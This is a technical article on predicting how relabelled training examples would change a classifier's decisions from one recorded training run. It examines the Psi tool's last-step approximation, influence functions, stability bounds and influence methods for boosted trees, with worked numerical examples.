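# Predicting how changed training labels alter a classifier from a single recorded training run

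## What changing a training label does to a gradient-descent run

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into vehicles and animals. A training algorithm derives the classifier's rule from labeled examples, so a wrong label can lead to a wrong decision later. The sure way to learn what other labels would have produced is to change them and train again, which requires a full training run for every set of labels. A family of methods that need less computation records one training run and uses it to estimate the decision that other labels would have led to.

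*Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (Chakarov, Nori and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a programmer, Alice, whose classifier tells vehicles from animals. Most of its decisions are right, but it classifies a small car as an animal because the script that collected her training data labelled all five cars in the training set as animals. Unaware of this, Alice flips the label of a training image, retrains, and sees no difference. The decision on her test car responds strongly only when she flips sets of labels that include several of the cars.

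To find out which labels caused the mistake, Alice has to work out what the decision would have been under many other labelings, and N training examples with two-valued labels allow 2^N of them. Even leave-one-out retraining, which trains again without each example in turn, takes N + 1 training runs, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. They add that related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects, which is Alice's difficulty with the five cars. Chakarov and colleagues built a debugging tool, Psi, to avoid the retraining.

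The same question arises outside debugging. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, consider people who want to contest a decision, such as a user banned for hate speech. In one example, a classifier flagged the sentence "We will never forget their heroism" as hateful, and correcting a single mislabelled training text would have reversed the decision. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) applies the idea to bias audits by testing whether changing a few training labels changes the decision on a particular case.

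### Logistic regression and its update

Alice's classifier uses logistic regression, a simple method that makes the arithmetic of a label change easy to follow. Stanford University's textbook slides, *Logistic Regression*, list the parts of any such classifier: features that represent the input, a function that turns them into a probability, an objective for learning, and an algorithm that optimises that objective.

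The features of an input are a list of numbers, x. The classifier has a list of parameters, θ, with one weight for each feature. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the products gives the score, z = θ·x. A positive score means "animal" here and a negative one means "vehicle". The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), converts the score into a probability p that the input is an animal. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of 3.9 becomes about 0.98.

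Write t for the label, with t = 1 for an animal and t = 0 for a vehicle. The loss on a training example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the example's label. It is about 0.02 when that probability is 0.98, and about 3.9 when it is 0.02. Training looks for the parameters with the smallest total loss. Lecture notes from the University of Washington work out the gradient, the direction in which the fit improves fastest, and observe that no formula gives the best parameters directly. The algorithm therefore has to approach them in steps. This is gradient descent: start somewhere, move a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. One step looks like this:

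θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + α Σᵢ (tᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ

Here θₖ, the iterate, is the vector of parameter values after step k, and the sequence of iterates is the trajectory. The step size α scales each step. The sum runs over the training examples, and pᵢ = σ(θₖ·xᵢ) is the probability that the current parameters give to example i. The residual tᵢ − pᵢ determines how strongly the example moves the parameters, and in which direction. Many practical versions use a batch of examples at each step or add a penalty on large parameters, but neither changes how the labels enter the update.

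The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. For logistic regression it is Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ, which contains no labels.

Much of the literature uses the labels −1 and +1 instead, including Chakarov and colleagues and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. With y = 2t − 1, one example contributes y σ(−yz) x to the update. The factor in front of x is 1 − p for y = +1 and −p for y = −1, so it equals t − p in both cases. The update in the main text of Chakarov and colleagues lacks the minus sign inside the sigmoid, but their appendix gives the correct gradient.

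### One step is linear in the labels, a whole run is not

If the iterate θₖ is fixed, every pᵢ is a known number and the labels enter the next iterate only through the terms tᵢ, so the update is a linear function of the labels. Flipping a label from 1 to 0 subtracts exactly α xᵢ from the new parameters, and flipping it from 0 to 1 adds the same amount, regardless of the example's score. This is a little harder to see in the −1/+1 notation, where y also appears inside the sigmoid, but *DIVINE* (Bhatt, Chien and colleagues, 2021) shows the same result in that notation. The gradients before and after a flip differ by yx, because σ(a) + σ(−a) = 1.

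Flipping the label of xᵢ therefore raises or lowers the score of a test input x* after that step by α xᵢ·x*. Label flips on examples that share features with x* change its score most, and the effects of several flips add up.

This picture holds for only one step, as a smaller version of Alice's problem with invented numbers shows. The training set contains only the five mislabelled cars, and every car, including the test car, has a single feature equal to 1. The parameter θ is then one number, which is also the test car's score. It starts at 0, and the run takes two steps with step size 1. In the first step, every car has p = 0.5, so five residuals of 0.5 raise the score to 2.5. In the second, p is 0.924 and each residual is 0.076, so the score rises only to 2.88. The table shows the same run with some of the cars correctly labelled as vehicles from the start.

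| Cars relabelled | Score after step 1 | Score after step 2 | Effect of the latest flip after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.88 | |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.41 | −1.47 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.39 | −1.02 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.39 | −0.78 |

After the first step, each flip has lowered the score by exactly 1. After the second step, the effects are unequal and all smaller than 2, the total from a direct effect of 1 per step. They differ because the second step computes its probabilities from the parameter value that the first step produced. With one car relabelled, p at the start of step 2 is 0.818 instead of 0.924. The four cars still labelled "animal" therefore have larger residuals and raise the score more, which offsets part of the flip's effect. The size of this offset depends on how steep the sigmoid is at the current score, and the flips have changed that score. The miniature also reproduces Alice's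 result that correcting one or two labels leaves the car classified as an animal, while correcting three makes it a vehicle.

In the general case, too, the first iterate after the start is linear in the labels. Each later iterate contains a sigmoid of the one before it, and a run may have thousands of steps. If the probabilities inside the run stayed nearly the same under the new labels, the whole run would be nearly linear in the labels, and a record of it would be enough to predict the new decision. The methods differ in whether they account for how changed parameters alter these probabilities at later steps.

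### Relabelling is a removal plus an insertion

Relabeling a training example is equivalent to removing it and adding a copy with the same features and the new label. Yang and colleagues express this in the training objective by subtracting the example's loss under the old label and adding its loss under the new one. Koh and Liang describe a gradual version, in which weight moves from the old copy to the new. Because the weight varies continuously while the label has only two possible values, calculus can be applied to the weight but not to the label.

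The decomposition is useful because much of the work on predicting the effects of data changes represents those changes as weights on training examples. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) state the task as predicting a model's output from the weights on a pool of possible training examples, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) builds on derivatives with respect to the same weights. Relabelling fits this scheme if the pool contains both the old and new copies of the example, since it changes the old copy's weight from 1 to 0 and the new copy's from 0 to 1.

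Relabelling an example is equivalent to removing it and inserting a copy with the new label, and these two changes can differ greatly in size. Suppose an example has label t = 1 and the classifier fits it well, with p = 0.98. Its residual is 0.02, so it contributes 0.02 times x to the gradient step, and removing it changes the step by that amount. Relabelling it also inserts a copy with t = 0 and a residual of −0.98, so the total change is 1.00 times x, fifty times as large.

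| Probability given to the current label | Change on removal | Change on relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 x | 1.00 x |
| 0.50 | 0.50 x | 1.00 x |
| 0.02 | 0.98 x | 1.00 x |

Removing an example therefore has nearly the same effect as relabelling it if the model fits it badly, but a very different effect if the model fits it well. Scores that estimate the effect of removal also depend on fit. Koh and Liang note that examples with high loss get more influence. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) shows that gradient-based estimates overlook examples the model already fits, and calls this the "low-loss penalty". Alice's cars are such examples. At the end of the miniature run, the classifier gives each of them a 95% probability of being an animal, so removing one would change the next step by only 0.05, even though these five labels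 cause the entire error.

The factor of fifty applies to a single step near the end of training. At the start of the miniature run, all the probabilities are 0.5 and relabelling is only twice as large a change as removal. Over both steps, removing one car lowers the score by 0.40, and relabelling it lowers the score by 1.47. Removing all five cars would leave the score at 0, with no evidence either way, while relabelling all five would take it to −2.88. If a run converges to a single minimum, its final parameters no longer depend on the early steps, and only the small final residuals matter.

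On real data the ratio is about five to eight, rather than fifty. Yang and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how many training examples must be altered to flip a decision, and compared relabelling with the better of two removal algorithms. On loan data with 21,120 training examples, flipping a decision took an estimated average of 67 relabelled examples or 440 removed ones. The averages were 139 and 637 for movie reviews, and 49 and 412 for hate speech. When they relabelled the chosen examples and retrained, the decision flipped in 72 to 87% of cases on these three datasets. The ratio is probably lower here because a search for examples to remove tends to select badly fitted ones, whose removal already makes a sizeable difference.

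A similar contrast appears in language models. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected influential examples from the data used to fine-tune four models, then either deleted them, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers but not their prompts. Deletion and extra weight had weak and inconsistent effects, while rewriting moved behaviour strongly in the intended direction. In a test of safety refusals, deleting the examples ranked most helpful changed the score on one set of harmful prompts from 0.792 to 0.784. Rewriting the same examples to discourage refusal lowered it to 0.334. Rewriting randomly chosen examples lowered it almost as much, to 0.346, so on that benchmark the kind of change mattered far more than the choice of examples. Luo and colleagues warn against treating rewriting as a stronger form of the reweighting that influence scores predict,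 because rewriting alters the gradient that an example contributes.

A method that accurately predicts the effect of removing a training example may still be inaccurate for relabelling one. Koh and Liang compared their estimates for a logistic regression on handwritten digits with leave-one-out retraining, using the 500 training examples with the largest estimated influence, and the two matched closely. But each test removed one example out of 55,000. Relabelling a well-fitted example disturbs the parameters much more than removing it, and the feedback from step to step grows with the disturbance. The direct check is to relabel and retrain, which requires deciding what the second run should share with the first.

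## Predicting the new classifier from the last recorded step

The way to estimate the effect of relabelling that takes the least computation is to assume that a second training run would differ from the recorded one only in its final update. Psi, a tool by Chakarov and colleagues, does this. It starts from the parameters just before the last step, redoes that step with the new labels, and computes the decision from the result. Because one step is linear in the labels, the predicted score is linear too.

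### What Psi records and recomputes

Psi computes a causal score for each label by sampling a large number of hypothetical labelings, and it needs the decision the classifier would make under each one. Retraining for every sample would take too long, and the training code, several hundred lines of optimised C++, is too complicated for the sampling software to analyse directly. Chakarov and colleagues therefore instrumented a production implementation of logistic regression by hand and ran it once on the original labels, saving the iterates, the step sizes from the library's line search, and the sigmoid's output for each training example.

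Let K be the number of steps. The last update starts from the penultimate iterate, θ_{K−1}, where training example i has the score zᵢ = θ_{K−1}·xᵢ. The robustness assumption is that the probabilities σ(zᵢ) at this point would not "change greatly" under other labels. Write yᵢ for the original label and Yᵢ for the new one, both −1 or +1. The paper's formula for the new classifier is then:

θ′ = θ_{K−1} + α Σᵢ Yᵢ σ(yᵢzᵢ) xᵢ

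The record supplies everything on the right except the new labels. The classifier assigns a test input x to the positive class if θ′·x ≥ 0, which amounts to a linear inequality:

c₀ + Σᵢ cᵢYᵢ ≥ 0, where c₀ = θ_{K−1}·x and cᵢ = α σ(yᵢzᵢ) xᵢ·x

Psi computes the coefficients once for each test input. After that, checking the inequality for a labelling only means adding up one number per training example. One of the paper's datasets has 2,000 movie reviews with 13,132 features each, so the check takes 2,000 additions. Computing the training scores for a single gradient step takes about 26 million multiplications, unless the program skips features that are zero.

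The formula assumes that the probabilities stay the same, and it also keeps θ_{K−1}, which earlier updates produced from the old labels. If the probabilities did stay the same throughout the run, flipping a label from 1 to 0 would subtract α xᵢ at every step, so after a thousand equal steps the flip would have shifted the parameters a thousand times as far as the formula predicts. Applying the robustness assumption to the whole run therefore requires a sum over all steps. Redoing only the last step predicts what would have happened if someone had changed the labels just before the final update.

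### An error in the printed weights

The formula's weight, σ(yz), is missing the minus sign that appears in the appendix's σ(−yz). Restoring the sign would not fully correct the formula, because the label appears both in front of the sigmoid and inside it in each example's contribution, and the formula replaces only the label in front.

The classifier fits an example with y = +1 and z = 4 well, so the example's correct contribution to the update is only 0.018 αx. If the label becomes −1 while the score stays at 4, the correct contribution becomes −0.982 αx, a change of exactly −αx. The table compares this result with the two versions that keep the old weight.

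| Weight | Contribution before the flip | Contribution after the flip | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ(yz), as in the main text | 0.982 | −0.982 | −1.964 |
| σ(−yz), with the old label kept inside | 0.018 | −0.018 | −0.036 |
| σ(−Yz), with the new label in both places | 0.018 | −0.982 | −1.000 |

The main text's weight nearly doubles the effect of this flip, and the appendix's weight makes it 28 times too small. For a badly fitted example with yz = −4, the two errors are swapped. Both versions give the right size only when the score is zero, since the sigmoid is then one half for either label. The main text's version also fails to return the recorded run's final parameters when no label changes, because it gives the well-fitted example a contribution of 0.982 where training used 0.018.

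The corrected formula uses the new label in both places:

θ′ = θ_{K−1} + α Σᵢ Yᵢ σ(−Yᵢzᵢ) xᵢ

This is still linear in the labels, because Yᵢ σ(−Yᵢzᵢ) equals the residual t′ᵢ − pᵢ, where t′ᵢ is the new label written as 0 or 1. Psi's central idea therefore still holds after the correction.

It is unclear whether the software contains the mistake. The final inequalities in the appendix again have the weight σ(yz), along with a stray minus sign in front of the whole update that would move the score in the wrong direction. But the appendix also explains that Psi stores the sigmoid outputs and reuses them for different labels using the identity σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Switching from the old label's weight to the new one's requires this identity, so Chakarov and colleagues may well have implemented the step correctly and only printed it wrongly.

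### A dot product times a step size

The corrected formula becomes simpler when compared with the update that training actually made. That update had the same starting point and the same probabilities, so both cancel:

θ′ = θ_K + α Σᵢ (t′ᵢ − tᵢ) xᵢ

For a test input x, each flipped label therefore moves the recorded final score up or down by α xᵢ·x, which is the effect of flipping that label in any single step. The size of this effect doesn't depend on the other training examples or the earlier steps. Psi could have made this prediction from the final parameters and one step size, without storing any probabilities.

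The formula changes slightly if each parameter has its own step size, which the appendix allows. Each feature's product is then multiplied by its own factor before the products are added. The formula also sums over the whole training set, but the paper describes the library's algorithm as a variant of stochastic gradient descent, which usually computes each update from a small batch of examples. If the last update used a batch, the predicted effect of relabelling any example outside it would be zero.

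The dot product is a crude measure of how one example affects another. Koh and Liang show this with a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative either. An estimate that leaves out the Hessian therefore treats every training 7 as helpful for recognising a test 7, and every training 1 as harmful. The full influence estimate shows that many of the harmful examples are 7s. The dot product leaves out the "resistance" of the other training examples, which the inverse Hessian measures. Parameters move more easily in a direction in which the rest of the data varies little. Psi's formula also leaves out this resistance. If the features of a movie review are word counts, the formula predicts that changing any training review from positive to negative will lower the score of every test review that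 shares a word with it.

The step size causes a more serious problem, because the true effect of relabelling does not depend on it in this way. If the loss has a single minimum and training reaches it, the final parameters depend on the labels, not on the size of the last step. The earlier small example with five mislabelled cars shows how far the prediction can be from the true effect. With a step size of 1 and 100 steps instead of two, the recorded run ends with a score of 6.24 for the test car. The table compares the last-step prediction with the score after retraining for 100 steps, for various numbers of corrected labels.

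| Cars relabelled | Predicted from the last step | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.24 | 6.24 |
| 1 | 5.24 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 4.24 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 3.24 | −0.41 |
| 4 | 2.24 | −1.39 |
| 5 | 1.24 | −6.24 |

The retrained classifier labels the car a vehicle once three of the five labels are corrected, but the last-step formula still predicts "animal" when all five are corrected. With a step size of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the recorded run ends at almost the same score, 6.2, and retraining with three corrected labels again gives −0.41. But the predicted effect of each flip is ten times smaller, so correcting all five labels lowers the predicted score only to 5.7. In a run whose steps shrink towards zero, the formula would eventually predict that changing the labels has no effect.

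A common factor does not change which labels have the largest predicted effect, so the formula could still rank them usefully. But the factor determines whether a set of flips pushes the score across zero, which Psi's inequality tests.

### Redoing several steps

Chakarov and colleagues say in their appendix that the same approach works for iterates "upto a fixed depth d". This may mean that the program goes back d steps in the record and retrains forward with the new labels. A depth of 1 would then be the last-step approximation, and a depth equal to the length of the run would be complete retraining.

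In the 100-step car example, redoing more steps quickly improves the prediction. With three labels corrected, redoing the last step gives a score of 3.24, redoing two gives 0.42, and redoing three gives −0.60, which has the right sign. Redoing five gives −0.41, the retrained value. With a step size of 0.1, however, the score takes about 30 steps to turn negative. The step sizes add up to about 3 in both cases, and this sum matters because it determines how far the parameters can move from their recorded values. With real data, the loss is usually nearly flat in some directions, and the parameters would take much longer to adjust along these.

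Psi also becomes slower from the second redone step onwards, because its score is no longer linear in the labels and every labelling needs its own d passes over the data. The inequality stays linear only if the program keeps the recorded probabilities in all d steps. The program then adds up d direct effects and ignores the feedback between them, and that feedback brought the car's score to the right value.

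### What algorithmic stability guarantees

Chakarov and colleagues support the robustness assumption by saying that some learning algorithms are "generally robust", so a small change in the input does not significantly alter the internal computations. They cite Bousquet and Elisseeff's *Algorithmic Stability and Generalization Performance*, which proves a related but considerably weaker result.

Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm β-stable if replacing any one example in any training set changes the loss on every possible input by at most β. They wanted to show that a stable algorithm performs about as well on new data as on its training data. They proved stability for a form of regression that minimises squared error plus a penalty on complicated functions, with β inversely proportional to the number of training examples. They expected the result to extend to classification but left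 this to future work.

*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002), a longer article, made the extension. It points out that bounding the decisions themselves cannot give a useful bound. A decision is either right or wrong, so β can only be 0 or 1, and 0 would mean that the algorithm returns the same classifier whatever the data, leaving Psi nothing to find. The article therefore bounds the score whose sign gives the decision. Its theorem covers any convex loss that changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the score. The logistic loss qualifies with a multiple of 1, according to *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond* (2022).

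The argument applies to logistic regression when the parameters minimise the average loss plus λ times their squared length. If no feature vector is longer than κ, removing one of n examples changes any score by at most κ²/(2λn), and replacing one changes it by at most twice that.

With 2,000 examples, κ = 1 and λ = 0.001, replacing one example can move a score by at most 0.5, which is a useful guarantee for a single change. But Chakarov and colleagues corrupted the labels of 200 of the 2,000 movie reviews, or 10%. Adding up the bound over 200 replacements gives 100, while the penalty already keeps all scores between about −26 and 26, so the theorem does not rule out these changes reversing any decision. More data would not help, because the bound for a fixed percentage of the labels does not shrink as the training set grows. The scores may actually move far less, but that does not follow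 from the theorem.

The theorem also doesn't describe anything inside a training run, since it compares two finished minimisers. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, give a result closer to what is needed for Psi. They run stochastic gradient descent on two datasets that differ in one example, with the same starting point and the same order of examples, and bound the distance between the two sets of parameters. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small enough, an update on a shared example never increases this distance, so it can grow only at steps that use the example that differs. After training, the expected distance is at most (2L/n) Σₖ αₖ, where L is the greatest possible length of one example's gradient.

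This bound holds for logistic regression without a penalty and applies to the iterates themselves, but it grows with every step. For 2,000 examples with feature vectors of length 1, the bound on the expected distance after a thousand steps of size 1 is 1 for one changed example and 200 for 200 changed examples. Hardt and colleagues also show that a penalty on the squared length of the parameters stops the growth, because each update then pulls the two runs together.

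Chen, Jin and Yu (2018) prove in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* that an iterative algorithm's instability and its remaining distance from the lowest training loss cannot both be very small in the worst case. An algorithm that converges faster has to be less stable. Their result covers whole classes of losses and data distributions, so an individual run may do better, but it rules out a general guarantee that well-trained classifiers barely change when their training data changes.

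The penalty matters a great deal here, and the training objective in Psi's appendix has none. Bousquet and Elisseeff state that algorithms that only minimise training error are not stable in their sense. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) show that the logistic regression loss has no minimum at any finite point if some choice of parameters classifies every training example correctly. Gradient descent with a suitable step size then makes the parameters grow without limit, and the score of every training example goes to positive or negative infinity, depending on its label.

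The movie reviews may well be such a case, because they have over six times as many features as examples. If no review's feature vector is a linear combination of the others, then for any labelling, some choice of parameters fits it. Training then drives a positive review's score towards plus infinity under its original label, but towards minus infinity if that label is flipped. The robustness assumption therefore fails most badly for the relabelled examples. The library behind Psi may have kept the scores finite by using a penalty or stopping early. Even then, the last-step formula would give a relabelled review a residual close to −1, as if the classifier had never been trained on the new label, whereas retraining would use the whole run to fit that label.

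Newer theory covers changes to many examples at once, but for other methods. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) study removing k of n examples from a logistic regression with d random features. They estimate the new minimum with a Newton step, a single jump from the old minimum whose direction and length depend on the curvature of the remaining loss. The average error grows like kd/n², apart from logarithmic factors. For the worst choice of k examples, it grows like (k² + kd)/n².

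The proof requires k and d to be much smaller than the square root of n, which is about 45 for 2,000 examples. The movie-review experiment exceeds both limits, with 200 wrong labels and 13,132 features. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect the behaviour to change abruptly outside this range, but their proof of small errors depends on using the curvature of the loss, which the last-step formula does not include.

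## The same assumption in boosted decision trees

Psi also handles boosted decision trees, where Chakarov and colleagues apply the robustness assumption to the whole training run instead of only its last step. The prediction is again linear in the labels, but it tends to make the effect of a flipped label too large, whereas the last-step formula for logistic regression made it far too small in the car example.

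### Gradient boosting

A decision tree sends an input through a series of yes/no tests, called splits, on its features until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. Gradient boosting, which Friedman (2001) introduced in *Greedy Function Approximation*, adds up the numbers from many small trees to get a score. It builds the trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors that remain after summing the earlier trees. With squared error as the loss, if an example's target is 10 and the trees so far add up to 7, the next tree's target for that example is 3.

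For other losses, Friedman treats the score of each training example as a parameter and computes which direction to move it to lower the loss. This is gradient descent on the predictions. The gradient is defined only at the training examples, so the algorithm fits a tree to it, and the tree extends the step to inputs outside the training set.

In a binary classifier, the sign of the score F gives the decision, and the probability of the positive class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−2sF)). The constant s sets how steep this curve is. Chakarov and colleagues write it as σ, but it has nothing to do with the sigmoid function σ(z). The direction in which example i should move is its pseudo-residual:

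rᵢ = 2s(tᵢ − pᵢ)

This is the ordinary residual times 2s. The algorithm chooses the splits of the next tree so that its leaves predict the pseudo-residuals well, and then gives each leaf the value

v = Σ rᵢ / Σ |rᵢ|(2s − |rᵢ|)

where both sums run over the training examples in that leaf. The numerator is the total gradient and the denominator the total curvature, so v is a Newton step for the leaf.

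### What one flipped label does to one leaf

Psi's tree formula assumes that changing the labels leaves the splits of every tree the same, so each training example lands in the same leaves as before. It also assumes that the earlier trees still give the training examples the same scores, so every pᵢ in the record remains valid.

Under these assumptions, flipping a label changes tᵢ by 1 and does not change pᵢ. The pseudo-residual therefore falls by 2s if the old label was positive and rises by 2s if it was negative. If y = ±1 is the old label, the change is −2ys, or −2yσ in the paper's notation.

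The denominator does not change. For a positive example, |rᵢ| is 2s(1 − pᵢ) and the other factor, 2s − |rᵢ|, is 2spᵢ. For a negative example, the two factors are swapped. Their product is 4s²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) in both cases and, like the Hessian of logistic regression, contains no label.

Take a leaf with three training examples and s = 1:

| Example | Label | p | Pseudo-residual | Share of the denominator |
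|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.84 |

The pseudo-residuals add up to 0.4 and the denominator is 2.16, so the leaf's value is 0.19. If A's label becomes 0, its pseudo-residual drops from 0.2 to −1.8, but its share of the denominator stays at 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. The leaf's value therefore falls to −1.6/2.16 = −0.74. Flipping B instead would lower the value by the same 0.93, although the classifier fits B much less well.

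The size of the change depends only on the denominator, which is small when the classifier is confident about every example in the leaf. Friedman uses the same quantity, p(1 − p) up to a constant, to decide which examples training can skip when it builds the next tree. He reports that, in earlier work, training could often skip 90 to 95% of the examples this way without losing accuracy. Skipping them is safe while the labels stay the same, but a skipped example whose label was flipped would have a pseudo-residual close to ±2, the largest possible.

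### Adding up the trees

The final score is a sum over trees, so Psi adds up the changes in all the leaves that the test input x reaches:

F′(x) = F(x) + Σₙ Σᵢ (Yᵢ − yᵢ)s / Dₙ

The outer sum runs over the trees, and the inner one over the training examples that share x's leaf in tree n. Dₙ is that leaf's denominator, and Yᵢ is the new label. The condition for a changed decision is again a linear inequality.

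Chakarov and colleagues print the pseudo-residual with the wrong sign in the exponent, as they did with the gradient in logistic regression. The sign is correct in the derivation they cite, from Burges's *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (2010). The error is harmless here because it replaces |rᵢ| with 2s − |rᵢ|, which changes neither the denominator nor the effect of a flip.

The missing learning rate is a more serious problem. Boosting libraries usually multiply each leaf's value by a small constant, such as 0.1, so that no single tree moves the scores too far. Chakarov and colleagues call s the learning rate and include no other factor. But s cannot limit each tree's effect, because Burges shows that the leaf values scale as 1/s and that s then cancels out of the loss, so the choice of s doesn't affect training. If the library used a learning rate of 0.1, the printed formula would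 overstate the effect of every flip by a factor of ten. The sum over trees needs the learning rate as an extra factor.

A training example that never shares a leaf with x has a coefficient of zero. Chakarov and colleagues point out that far fewer labels therefore affect a given decision than in logistic regression, where every label affects the same parameters. They use this to explain why Psi traced errors in real data more accurately with trees. In actual training the zeros are not exact, because a flipped label changes the scores of the other examples in its leaf. Those examples then affect the leaves they reach in later trees, and some of these leaves may contain x.

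### Later trees undo part of the change

As in logistic regression, flipping a label changes the pseudo-residuals of the other examples, and the next trees offset part of the flip's effect. Psi's formula keeps those pseudo-residuals at their old values, so it leaves out this correction and usually overstates the effect.

The example of the five mislabelled cars shows by how much. The cars have identical features, so no split can separate them, and the assumption about splits holds exactly. If the run starts from a score of 0 and builds two trees, with s = 1 and a learning rate of 1, the first tree adds 1 to the cars' score and the second adds 0.57.

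| Cars relabelled | Predicted by Psi's formula | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 2 | −1.14 | 0.20 |
| 3 | −2.49 | −0.20 |
| 4 | −3.84 | −0.69 |
| 5 | −5.19 | −1.57 |

The formula predicts that correcting two labels is enough for the model to classify the test car as a vehicle, but retraining shows that it takes three. The prediction is exact for the first tree, where each flip lowers the value by 0.4. For the second tree, the formula predicts a drop of 0.95 per flip, but the first flip lowers the value by only 0.48.

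The error grows with more trees. As the recorded run's predictions for the cars become more confident, the denominators shrink, and the predicted effect of a flip grows nearly threefold with each additional tree. After five trees, the formula predicts that correcting one label lowers the score by 29, when it actually lowers it by 2.4. The error should be smaller in real runs, because leaves that contain both labels keep larger denominators and many libraries add a constant to the denominator.

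Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of this omission on real data, for removed examples instead of relabelled ones. In *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*, they introduced LeafRefit, which keeps all the splits but recomputes the leaf values tree by tree, so that later trees respond to earlier changes. A shortcut called SinglePoint ignores that response, as Psi does. They compared each method's ranking of examples with the ranking from leave-one-out retraining on census data, scoring how well the top 100 agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement. Among removals that left the splits unchanged, LeafRefit scored 1.00 and SinglePoint 0.38.

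They also ran both methods on hospital records from which they had deleted most of the readmitted patients in their forties. The few who remained were the most influential group under both methods. SinglePoint overstated the size of their average influence, giving −0.525 against LeafRefit's −0.384, but understated it for readmitted patients of other ages, giving 0.084 against 0.124.

### Keeping the splits fixed

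LeafRefit corrects for the later trees but still assumes that the splits do not change. Sharchilev and colleagues justify this by noting that leaf values respond smoothly to small changes in the data, whereas a split either stays the same or changes abruptly. When removing an example did change the splits, LeafRefit's agreement with leave-one-out retraining fell from 1.00 to 0.10. This seems to be strong evidence against assuming fixed splits, though only for removing one example at a time.

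Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) tested what happens when many labels change together. Their *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* compares eight methods on 22 datasets and four boosting libraries. Besides LeafRefit and leave-one-out retraining, the main ones are:

- LeafInfluence, also by Sharchilev and colleagues, which replaces LeafRefit's recomputation with derivatives of the leaf values with respect to an example's weight.
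- BoostIn, their own method, which sums an example's direct effect on the test loss over the trees where it shares a leaf with the test input.
- TreeSim, which only measures how often two examples share leaves, giving more weight to small leaves, and counts the result as positive if their labels agree and negative if they differ.

BoostIn is the method closest to Psi's formula. Brophy and colleagues estimate the effect of relabelling an example by subtracting the influence of the relabelled copy from that of the original. With the logistic loss, the terms that do not depend on the label cancel, leaving Psi's change for each leaf, including the learning rate. BoostIn then multiplies this change by the slope of the test loss at that stage of training.

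In the label-editing experiment, each method ranked the training examples by their influence on one test example. Brophy and colleagues changed the labels of the top 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2% to a target label, which in binary tasks was the opposite of the model's prediction. They retrained after each batch and measured how much the loss on the test example rose. They repeated this for 100 random test examples per dataset and averaged each method's rank over the batch sizes, libraries and datasets.

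The slowest methods could run only on the 13 smaller datasets, which have between 768 and 30,000 examples. Six are for binary classification, including spam detection and credit risk, and most of the others are for predicting a number. Training used 80% of the data, so 2% of the training labels is 16 labels in the smallest credit dataset and 480 in the largest.

LeafRefit ranked first. LeafInfluence, TreeSim and TREX also ranked high. TREX combines the similarity of two examples with a weight learned by a simpler substitute model. BoostIn ranked lower, though it raised the loss about as much as LeafInfluence and TreeSim did. Leave-one-out retraining did poorly here, as in the rest of the study. The table shows how long each method took to compute the influence of every training example on one test example in the 30,000-person credit dataset.

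| Method | Splits can change | Later trees respond | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | yes | yes | 3,250 |
| LeafRefit | no | yes | 35,359 |
| LeafInfluence | no | yes | 33,430 |
| BoostIn | no | no | 0.21 |
| TreeSim | no | no | 0.07 |

LeafRefit was slower than leave-one-out retraining on all 13 datasets, so there is little reason to use it to save computation. TreeSim's good result is more useful. TreeSim ignores how well the classifier fits an example, which matters a great deal for removal. But flipping an example's label changes its pseudo-residual by the same amount whatever the fit, which is probably why shared leaves alone predict so much of the effect of relabelling.

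BoostIn did better when the target was a whole set of test examples. Brophy and colleagues summed the influences over a validation set, then randomised the labels of the top-ranked training examples in steps of 5%, up to half the data. BoostIn clearly ranked first when they measured how much performance fell on other test examples. They also corrupted 40% of the training labels and tested how well each method found the wrong ones. There, BoostIn was only slightly better than checking the examples with the highest loss first.

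Leave-one-out retraining measures the effect of each single change exactly, so its failure is odd. To find the reason, Brophy and colleagues removed examples one by one in the order leave-one-out ranked them. Removing the first example raised the test loss more than removing any other method's first choice, but removing the top two raised it less, on average, than removing only the first. Removing one example had already changed which training examples shared leaves with the test input. Much of an example's measured effect thus came from a particular rearrangement of the splits, which the next removal could reverse. Recomputing the ranking after every removal helped, but LeafRefit and BoostIn still overtook leave-one-out as the number of removals grew.

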